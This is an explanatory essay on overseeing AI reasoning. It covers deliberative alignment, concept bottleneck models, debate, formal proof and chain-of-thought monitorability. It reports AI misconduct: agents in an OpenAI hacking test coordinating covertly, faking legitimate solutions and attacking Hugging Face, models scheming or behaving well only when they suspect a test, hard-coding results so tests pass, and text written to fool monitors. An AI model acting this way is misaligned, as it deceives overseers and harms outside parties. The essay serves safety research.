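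Some of the benefit may still come without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether whole solutions were right. The models also got better at finding the first wrong step, which fits what Uesato and colleagues saw four years earlier. The gains were smaller for agents than for mathematics, because an agent often fails by leaving something out, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

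### Teaching a model to reason about rules

The methods so far mostly try to make reasoning correct. Safety training also tries to make a model consider the right rules, and OpenAI does this by showing it examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which the company used for its first reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
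2. It gives the model a set of prompts together with the relevant part of its written safety policy. The model reasons about the policy and answers, and a grader that knows the policy filters the results.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it.
4. In reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy scores the model's answers. At this stage the grader does not see the chain of thought.

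BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, compares the last stage to ordinary training on human feedback, but with a model instead of people judging the outputs. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic site and asks for a reply that doesn't reveal the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls that the policy forbids helping people evade the police, and refuses. OpenAI found that its o1 model resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests.

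Deliberative alignment constrains both the reasoning and the conclusion, and OpenAI calls it a combination of process and outcome supervision. The fine-tuning examples constrain what the reasoning says, because the model learns to imitate them. The later reward grades only the conclusion. OpenAI's rule against supervising the reasoning, which Pachocki defends, is consistent with this method only if the rule covers rewards and not the examples that a model imitates.

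The examples could make mentions of policy less informative to a monitor, because a model that has learned to write about policy may do so even when the policy has little effect on its answer.

Other work supports teaching reasons as well as behaviour. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that models trained only to refuse harmful requests relied on superficial cues, while models trained to reason from guidelines handled unfamiliar attacks better. Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough for its Claude models, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective. In separate experiments, Anthropic taught a model its specification before fine-tuning it on simple conversations. The good behaviour carried over to complex agent tasks in which the model could protect itself or its goals by acting unethically.

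The OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in is an example of what these methods are meant to prevent. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. A model that understood the reason for the rule might have applied it more widely.

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They used deliberative alignment, training models to reason about a written specification that forbade covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information. Covert actions became much rarer. But the models also reasoned more about whether someone was testing them, and a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. The fall in covert actions may therefore overstate how much the models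 would improve in ordinary use.

The researchers could see this complication because the models wrote it down. If a grader had penalised talk of being tested, the models might have continued to suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Correct steps, acceptable steps and endorsed conclusions

Supporters of content supervision often conflate correct steps, acceptable steps and endorsed conclusions. A step is correct if it is true or follows from what came before, and acceptable if people are comfortable with the model thinking it. A conclusion is endorsed if people approve of it.

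Even in the invoice repair, the verdict on a reasoning step can depend on whether graders check that it is correct, harmless or plausible. "Returning the stored totals would pass every test" is correct, but a safety grader might punish it. "The tests pass, so the function must be right" sounds harmless but is a mistake. Reviewers might reject the true explanation of the bug if it is the rounding rule that no engineer suspected. Lightman and colleagues combined two of these criteria when they told people labeling mathematics to mark a step down if it was either incorrect or unreasonable.

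The case is strongest for supervising whether steps are correct, especially when the graded text is a finished piece of work. Developers can check a grader of correctness against something other than people's approval. DeepSeek's verifier scored the proof the model submitted, and developers can grade a written explanation of a code change the same way, without grading the private reasoning behind it.

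Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, though, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers and outcome rewards already favour sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other domains bad behaviour can earn a higher reward than good behaviour, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. Step supervision would then have more to correct, but graders would find it harder to tell which steps are correct. Grading is harder still for the decades-long forecasts that Ought cared about, because a grader usually can't establish whether a step is correct and has to settle for whether it looks reasonable.

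The case for training a model to reason in acceptable steps depends on the method. Examples can show a model what to consider without penalising it for what it writes later. Penalising unacceptable thoughts may only teach the model to hide them. DeepSeek nevertheless used such a penalty when it trained R1. It graded helpfulness on the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but graded safety on the reasoning as well.

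Endorsement is a reasonable target when the developer gets to decide what is right, such as which requests a model should refuse. On questions of fact, it limits the model to what its judges can recognise as true. Even the best judges that Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. The models must have overlooked some of the other 60%, but they may also have had good reasons that no expert wrote down, and a reward for matching the experts gives no credit for those.

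## The case for forcing reasoning through human concepts or structured argument

Reasoning models write readable text largely because of a learned tendency, which later training can weaken. Some researchers would therefore design systems so that a model has to reach its answer through concepts or arguments that people can check.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) of Guide Labs argue in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that interpretability "has to be designed in". The company trains its language models on this principle. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give their reasons for distrusting explanations recovered from a finished model in the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off a network's activations, can show that the information is there but not that the network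 uses it. A chain of thought has a similar weakness, because ordinary training never ties it to the computation behind the answer. *From Found to Designed* (2026) proposes that developers treat concepts as a basic design choice, like the attention mechanism or the way a model splits text into tokens.

### Concept bottleneck models

The best-known design of this kind comes from image recognition. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a neural network into two stages. The concept stage, g, turns an input x, such as a photograph, into scores for a list of named concepts. The answer stage, f, produces an answer from those scores alone, without access to the photograph, so the whole model computes f(g(x)).

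Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in about 36,000 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs. Every training example needs labels for its concepts as well as its answer. The model can then learn by minimising

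loss = L_answer(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where y is the right answer, cⱼ is the true value of concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the answer. This is joint training, in which both stages learn together. In sequential training, the concept stage learns first and the answer stage then learns from its predictions. In independent training, the answer stage learns from the true concept labels and meets predicted scores only once the model is in use.

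| Training | What the answer stage learns from | Birds misidentified | Typical error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished concept stage | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Predictions of a concept stage that is still learning | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the sequential model also matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. Radiologists define the arthritis grade partly by the same ten concepts, while the 112 bird attributes leave out many of the differences between species.

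Suppose a photograph shows a yellow-billed cuckoo with its beak in shadow. The concept stage gives "black bill" a score of 0.8, "yellow bill" 0.1 and "reddish-brown wings" 0.9. With invented weights, the answer stage might compute:

- black-billed cuckoo: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4
- yellow-billed cuckoo: (3 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.9) = 1.2

The model picks the black-billed cuckoo. A birdwatcher who reads the scores can see that the bill colour is wrong and set "black bill" to 0 and "yellow bill" to 1, which requires recognising a yellow beak but not the species. The totals become 0 and 3.9, and the model now answers yellow-billed cuckoo.

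Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independently trained model did best, because its answer stage had learned from true concept values. Corrections slightly increased the error of one joint model trained with a very small λ. Training had allowed that model's concepts to shift towards whatever helped predict the grade, so its concept values no longer had the same meaning as a radiologist's.

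The bottleneck also made the bird model rely less on irrelevant clues. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck model. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the concept stage is trained on that attribute against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

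### When a score carries more than its name

These benefits depend on each score measuring only the concept it is named after, but scores often carry other information too, which researchers call concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a person is male. The model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps to predict the answer. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, so the usual tests don't detect it.

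Leakage is possible because a concept score is usually a probability, not a plain yes or no. Suppose the concept stage learns to give "yellow bill" a score of 0.93 for one yellow-billed species and 0.97 for another. A person would read both as "yes", but the answer stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. The concept loss barely discourages this. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the losses for the two scores differ by about 0.04. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, that changes the total loss by only 0.0004. Predicting the species more accurately can easily reduce the total loss by more than that.

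*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits the discovery of leakage to two groups. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found it in jointly trained models, and Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) then found it in sequential ones. The second finding is more surprising, because a sequential model's concept stage is trained only to predict concepts, not to help the answer stage. Its scores still reflect other features of the image, and the answer stage learns to use that extra information.

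Rounding every score to 0 or 1 may not be enough. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues had made standard. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept labels, based on a majority vote. A model can therefore recognise the species first and then fill in the attributes it has learned for that species, including those of a tail that is out of the picture. The rounded scores would then be perfectly accurate while encoding only the species.

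Saralajew and colleagues then gave classifiers only the attributes that people had marked in each individual photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas concept bottleneck models commonly report over 70%. This comparison overstates leakage somewhat, because a single online worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a network may see shades of colour that a yes-or-no label can't record. But other tests also suggest leakage. When the researchers let the network look only at small patches of the image, the accuracy they could get from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the network often used the bird's head to score attributes of the wings and tail.

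This leakage also undermines corrections. If the score for "curved beak" really tracks the species, the answer stage has learned to use it as evidence about the species. A birdwatcher who changes the score to match the beak will then unintentionally change that evidence too. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting a leaky model can make it less accurate, because the correction removes the extra information that the answer relied on.

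A model can score low on leakage without having a working concept bottleneck. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two leakage scores. The first measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do, and the second measures how much more they reveal about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both to four designs. On the first score, the basic bottleneck got 0.052. Concept embedding models, which replace each concept's single number with a whole vector to improve accuracy, got 0.098. An energy-based design got the lowest score, 0.002, but only because it bypasses the bottleneck and predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

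Some leakage may be worth having. Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need extra information to be accurate. A fixed list restricts the content of reasoning as well as its form, since a model can't express an idea that no concept on the list covers. Developers who want full accuracy have to add concepts, tolerate leakage or give the model a path around the bottleneck. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such a path as leakage too.

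Leakage matters for written reasoning because it can happen without anyone intending it. Training uses any spare capacity in a readable format if doing so improves the answer, and ordinary prose has far more spare capacity than 112 scores. In the extreme case, this becomes steganography. A chain of thought trained with an outcome reward is in some ways like a joint bottleneck with λ set to zero. Nothing in the reward requires the words to keep their usual meanings, and the same model writes and reads the text.

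*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) suggests one way to keep a model from developing a private code. In its system, a captioner describes an image in ordinary language, and a text classifier predicts the answer from the description. The two are trained separately, so the captioner gets no feedback on which wordings help the classifier. Applying the same idea to reasoning models would mean having a separately trained model finish the task from the written reasoning.

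### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A bird classifier needs a hundred or so concepts, whereas a language model may need to discuss anything. Early concept bottlenecks for language models only classified texts. Text Bottleneck Models used GPT-4 to score the concepts in each text, which took so many queries that the researchers used only 250 texts from each dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), by Sun and colleagues, did without GPT-4's labels, so its method could handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts. It also extended the approach to generating text.

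An incomplete list of concepts is a much bigger problem when a model generates text. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a design that adds an unlabelled path beside the named concepts. To keep that path from duplicating the concepts, developers train a classifier to detect them in it and train the path to make that detection fail. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead puts concept bottlenecks at several layers, while most earlier designs had a single one near the output. So far it has been compared with other concept models on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, which are much easier than open-ended reasoning.

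The most ambitious system is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. To supply its concepts, Guide Labs built an automatic pipeline that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts, from broad topics such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting.

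Steerling's bottleneck sits between the main network and the layer that chooses words. It breaks the network's internal state into three parts:

state = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The roughly 100,000 discovered concepts are patterns the model learns on its own. The residual is whatever the other two parts do not capture. The final layer adds up the contributions, so a user can see exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score, and can turn a concept up or down.

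Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the model's output passes through the concepts as

(|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|),

where each term is that part's contribution to a word's score. The average was 85% after pretraining and 89% in the final version, so about 11% of the final model's output bypasses the concepts altogether. The share that bypasses the *named* concepts must be larger, because the formula also counts discovered ones. If the named concepts contributed 1 point to a word's score, the discovered ones 7.9 and the residual 1.1, the result would still be 89%. Training also pushes the discovered concepts to absorb everything that the named ones miss. Anyone who wants names for them has to supply the names afterwards, and so is back to interpreting a finished model.

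The residual makes the bottleneck weaker than its name suggests. It is defined as whatever is left over, so the three parts always add up to the network's original state and no information is lost. Ismail and colleagues had described a stricter design, with no residual, in December 2025. Madsen and colleagues tested that option on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, but kept the residual after finding that the model did much worse without it. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which guessing gets 25%, accuracy levelled off at around 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it.

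More encouragingly, Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be true because Guide Labs randomly switches off the residual during training, which teaches the model not to depend on it too heavily. But a benchmark average could miss a rare behaviour that depends on the residual.

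The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects on different grounds. It calls the method an example of the "Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it, and warns that the listed concepts may have no real effect on the model's decisions. The concepts do seem to affect the output, since each one's contribution feeds directly into the word scores. It is less certain that their names describe them fully. Madsen and colleagues themselves describe how a concept called "sports" could also carry information about gender. Changing that concept would have exactly the predicted effect on the output, but its name would describe only part of what had changed.

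To limit such leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's own concept predictions with the correct labels for much of pretraining. It later phased this out because no correct labels are available when people use the model. The overlap it measured between named and discovered concepts then rose from 1.5 to 2.9 as it trained the model to follow instructions.

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size, which came out between 2023 and early 2025 and used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison is weak evidence of how much the concepts reduce performance, because LLaMA 2 and LLaDA both used about twice Steerling's computing power, yet one scored 48.2% and the other 61.8%. Guide Labs has better evidence from smaller models that it trained with and without the concept module. The models with the module performed slightly worse,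 and the gap didn't grow with scale.

Even a perfect bottleneck of this kind would leave out much of the information useful to a monitor. Steerling's concepts are mostly topics, and they describe the network's state after it has finished its computation for a token. If the invoice agent worked this way, "software testing" and "accounting" would probably be active whether it was fixing the bug or fooling the tests. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make the whole model understandable. They hope future developers will write rewards in terms of concepts, so that training targets which concepts a model uses to decide. That would turn the bottleneck into a content constraint and create an incentive for the model to hide information in the residual.

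### Debate

A list of concepts shows what an answer draws on but not how the parts support it. Structured argument requires a model to lay out that support in pieces small enough for a person to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides which won, and training rewards the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a debater would find it easier to expose a lie than to defend one.

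In the recursive form of debate, the systems break a claim down until they reach something the judge can check. With the invoice repair, it might go like this:

1. The agent claims that its function gives the right total for every invoice.
2. It splits this into smaller claims: the function reads every item, adds up the amounts and rounds the result correctly.
3. Its opponent picks one to dispute, for example that the function adds up the amounts.
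4. The agent splits that claim again, and they continue until they are arguing about a single line of code. The judge looks at the line and sees that it returns a stored total.

If every claim in a debate splits into ten and the argument is six levels deep, it ends in a million small claims, but the judge checks only one. This matters because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument short enough for an AI to work with may become impossibly long once spelled out in steps a person can judge. Debate lets people explore one path through the long version without anyone writing it all down.

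Debate constrains both the form of an argument and its content. Its rules fix the argument's structure, but the reward depends on the judge's verdict, so a system can still gain by being persuasive and wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials with human debaters and judges. They found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, cross-examination can stop a dishonest debater from using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning only after hearing the reply.

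They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing a fatal error that nobody can find. For example, a 600-digit number might be the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing either factor. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, and claims separately that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, but finding it would mean narrowing down a factor, which neither debater can do. If the rules require the opponent to name the false claim, a guess will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

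Here the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but most disputes have no such test. The judge also can't simply accept the opponent's claim that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about every sound argument. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might limit debate and other methods that train AI by breaking hard questions into easier ones. Ought's proposal to supervise short steps is also vulnerable, since every step can look fine to its grader while the whole is wrong.

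*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of naming the false one. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that part.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 assertions a probability of 99.9%, which amounts to expecting one false assertion without identifying it. The prover can gain an advantage only by choosing an assertion whose estimate is badly off, so a dishonest prover doesn't benefit from an error that it can't find either. The estimates also count against the argument as a whole, which needs all 1,000 assertions to be true. If each independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true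 is only 37%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, but the proof assumes that arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that fails unless 1,000 separate assertions are all true is unstable, since lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability that they are all true from 100% to 37%. An honest debater therefore needs a more stable argument, perhaps one with several independent lines of support. Some true claims may not have a stable argument, and the method can't establish those.

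### Machine-checked proof

Debate still relies on a person to judge the last step, but a proof assistant such as Lean uses a program. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. An invalid step fails the check however persuasive it is. This holds even in a long proof, because the kernel checks every step rather than following one path through the argument, as a debate does.

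Machine-checked proof is the extreme case of a constraint on form. It lets the author use any strategy but allows no gaps. It also makes it possible to check a proof without understanding it. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that the referees, after years of work, would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales and a large team then wrote a formal version, which proof assistants finished checking in 2014. People no longer had to rely on the referees to check the proof, although hardly anyone could follow the whole argument. Prover-verifier games, which train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, are meant to keep more of the argument understandable to readers.

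People do have to read the statement of the theorem. For the invoice function, the theorem might be that the result equals the sum of the items, rounded to the nearest cent, for every possible invoice. No proof of this could exist for code that returns three stored totals. But if the bug comes from the company's unusual rounding rule and the statement has that rule wrong, the agent can prove that a faulty function satisfies the statement.

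For many tasks, nobody can write such a statement. No theorem can express whether a diagnosis is right for a particular patient or whether a policy will do more good than harm. A proof also covers only the claim it proves, so the invoice agent could prove its repair correct and, in the same session, copy the company's customer records to an outside server.

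## Whether the written reasoning carries the real reasoning

A rule that makes the invoice agent reason in English helps its overseers only if the English is related to what the agent does. A machine-checked proof doesn't have this problem, because its validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. A monitor reads a chain of thought as evidence of the model's real reasoning, and researchers disagree about how good that evidence is.

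### The case against reading it

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to call the text a model writes before answering "intermediate tokens" instead of reasoning. They accept that producing these tokens improves models' performance, but object to the assumption that the tokens lead to the answer by steps a reader could follow.

Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of the "aha" that R1 wrote in the middle of a problem, which DeepSeek presented as one of the model's most impressive behaviours. They point out that while a person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, R1's next forward pass differs from the one before only in having one more token of input, so they see no inner event that the word could describe. They also criticise DeepSeek's efforts to stop R1 from mixing English and Chinese, because text that looks like English isn't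 necessarily interpretable, and the same criticism could be made of an English-only rule.

Members of the same group tested the idea in 2025 by training small transformers to find routes through mazes. Some models learned from accurate records of a search algorithm's steps, and others from records unrelated to the maze being solved. The models trained on unrelated records did about as well, so the meaning of the records can't explain why they helped. But none of these models were pretrained on human writing, and that pretraining is the main reason to expect a large model to use words in their ordinary senses.

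Another objection is that developers adopted chain of thought because it made models better at hard problems, which doesn't require a full account of the model's thinking. The forward pass that reads the prompt is already a large computation, and so is each pass that writes a token. A model could therefore do something troubling before it writes anything, or while it writes about something else. Asking it to write down everything wouldn't solve this, because if it has settled on an answer before it starts writing, the text may be an explanation made up to fit that answer.

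Sceptics would therefore base oversight on actions and activations. Kambhampati and colleagues don't extend their criticism to tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other programs, because a command has a meaning outside the model. Some interpretability researchers would put more work into reading activations, where the computation takes place.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it said it suspected a test. Researchers then steered its activations away from patterns they associated with that suspicion, and for some patterns it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. The model's text had already revealed the suspicion, but researchers had to steer the activations to show that it affected behaviour. Henry builds probes that read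 activations and treats them as one layer of defence among several. Other researchers have trained models to evade a probe completely, though only with access to the probe or control over training.

### Hints that models don't mention

The best-known evidence for the sceptics comes from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In the other cases, a monitor reading the chain of thought would have seen an argument for the hinted answer but no mention of the hint.

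Supporters of monitoring reply that following such a hint takes no work, so the model doesn't need to write about it. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and others at Google DeepMind made hints harder to use, for example by encoding them, so that a model had to work them out in writing. The models then struggled to evade monitors.

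This reply leaves a lot uncovered, since flattery, prejudice and a boss's known opinion all resemble the easy hint more than the encoded one. For monitoring to work, the particular influence of concern must also depend on the written reasoning. In Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis task, the influence of the patient's sex did not, and the text hardly ever mentioned it.

### Measuring what a monitor can find

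Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a record of the real reasoning to compare with the written text. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's test suite, takes the more practical approach of measuring whether a monitor can correctly predict a particular property of the model's behaviour. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, since even a perfectly faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

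Their suite has three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt, then ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. In one, the model judges whether the author of a real anecdote behaved badly, and some prompts include the user's own opinion.
- Process tests use maths and physics problems that have only a few known solutions. One asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, must travel to cover 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes to the answer. When the model gets it right, the monitor looks for one of those routes in the text.
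- Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If an impossible coding task ends with every test passing, the model must have cheated.

The suite's g-mean² score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose the invoice agent makes 200 repairs and hard-codes the totals in 40 of them. The monitor flags 32 of those 40, a true positive rate of 0.8, and clears 144 of the other 160, a true negative rate of 0.9. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging repairs by coin toss would average 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

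Guan and colleagues avoid more familiar measures such as F1 because F1 depends on how often the model cheats. F1 combines the share of cheats caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and in this example it is 0.73. If a better-behaved agent hard-coded the totals in only 20 of 1,000 repairs, and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, F1 would drop to 0.24 while the product stayed at 0.72. The product is fairer for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to the workload of checking alarms. In the second case, 98 of the monitor's 114 alarms would be false.

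Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that picks D 25% of the time by guessing among four options. Given a hint for D, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D 85% of the time. Researchers see only the 60-point rise, from which they can conclude that the hint caused at least 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or 71%, of the D answers. The true figure is 94%. A monitor that flags 71% of the D answers gets a perfect sensitivity score, even though it could miss a quarter of the influenced answers. These tests can therefore make a chain of thought look more informative than it is.

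Process tests have a different weakness. They have no clear negatives, because a wrong answer may come from a valid method and a slip in arithmetic. The score is therefore the share of correct solutions in which the monitor finds a known route. Finding the route makes it very likely, but not certain, that the model used it.

GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, did much better when it saw only the chain of thought than when it saw only tool calls and final answers. Seeing everything generally worked best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unusual in that its actions were relatively informative, while its chain of thought was the least informative of any model tested. Actions and answers can also mislead. In a few cases during OpenAI's training runs, text in an agent's final response, apparently written to fool a reward model, also fooled the monitors.

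Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. When Guan and colleagues raised a model's reasoning effort, the model wrote more and the monitor's score tended to rise. Scores were quite low for short chains of thought. Developers can therefore make a model somewhat easier to monitor by using more computation.

The failures mostly fit the idea that necessity matters. In one group of tests, the model's tools were broken or essential information was missing, and it could misbehave by claiming to have done the task. Monitors missed some of these lies, which take no planning. In the other outcome-property tests, the only misses Guan and colleagues found seemed to come from wrong labels.

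These results strongly suggest that the text is informative to a reader, because meaningless text wouldn't improve a monitor's predictions. They don't show that the text causes the behaviour, but a monitor can use text to predict behaviour that the text doesn't cause. The tests are limited because all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting other OpenAI models' reasoning. The company's newer models are also harder to monitor.

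### Readable and complete text

Emmons and colleagues use an easier method that doesn't require a hidden behaviour to detect. Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores existing chains of thought for legibility and coverage. They leave out wrong answers so that confusion on a problem the model can't solve doesn't lower the score. A chain of thought isn't marked down for wrong turns as long as it includes the necessary steps. If the model says it guessed on a multiple-choice question, it gets full marks for coverage, since there was no further reasoning to report.

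To check the grader, they deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language at least halved its legibility score. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score, often without affecting legibility. The grader then scored five leading models of 2025 between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. It still found lapses, including cases where GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a final solution that its reasoning never mentioned.

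Written reasoning can get perfect scores and still be unfaithful. Emmons and colleagues make this less likely by using hard problems, which the model should need to write out its reasoning to solve. They recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ask whether a reader can tell which steps changed the outcome. They stop a model after each step, let it finish 50 times from there, and count how often it reaches its original answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that share. In one geometry problem, the model twice checked for a mistake, in similar words. The first check changed nothing, but the second found a sign error in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42.

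Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it shifts the chance by more than 0.1. Only 1.8% of the steps in one small model's outputs were consequential. They asked other language models to judge from the text which steps these were. Random ranking would have scored about 0.02 on their scale, and a perfect reader only about 0.5 to 0.6, because the measurements of importance are noisy. The best judge without training for the task scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Trained judges reached 0.28 to 0.30 when the final answer was wrong, but no more than 0.10 when it was right.

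In wrong solutions, the decisive step was often the line that stated the answer, which may have given the judges an easy clue. In correct solutions, they mostly failed to find the decisive steps. This is a concern for training with step grades, because a step grader has to judge each step's value from its text. It matters less for monitoring, because a monitor can spot a plan to cheat without knowing exactly which sentence determined the outcome.

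In an experiment related to the hint studies, Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 anecdotes to judge. Its responses contained at least one consequential step 58% of the time without a hint, but only 15% of the time with a hint about the verdict. The hint usually determined the answer before the model wrote anything, so even a sentence that admitted to following the hint may have had no effect on the answer.

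But a step can have zero importance on this measure and still be essential. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets it right from any starting point. Each intermediate result is necessary, but none changes the chance of success because the model would have produced it anyway. They also describe problems as "effectively solved before the response begins" when a response is likely to succeed from the first step, which was true of 61% of responses with reasoning mode and 24% without it. But each of the 50 continuations includes all the reasoning still to come. A high chance of success at the start therefore doesn't show that the later reasoning is unnecessary, just as someone who always gets long division right still needs to work it out on paper.

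The judges in this study were language models, and the reasoning came from small Qwen models working mostly on mathematics. Human judges might do better or worse, and larger models may write their reasoning differently.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages in a software repository, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

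*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought.

The agents' written reasoning helped explain behavior that would have been hard to understand from their actions alone. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't submit them because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check, but many agents spent days trying to fake a legitimate solution, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer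 worked.

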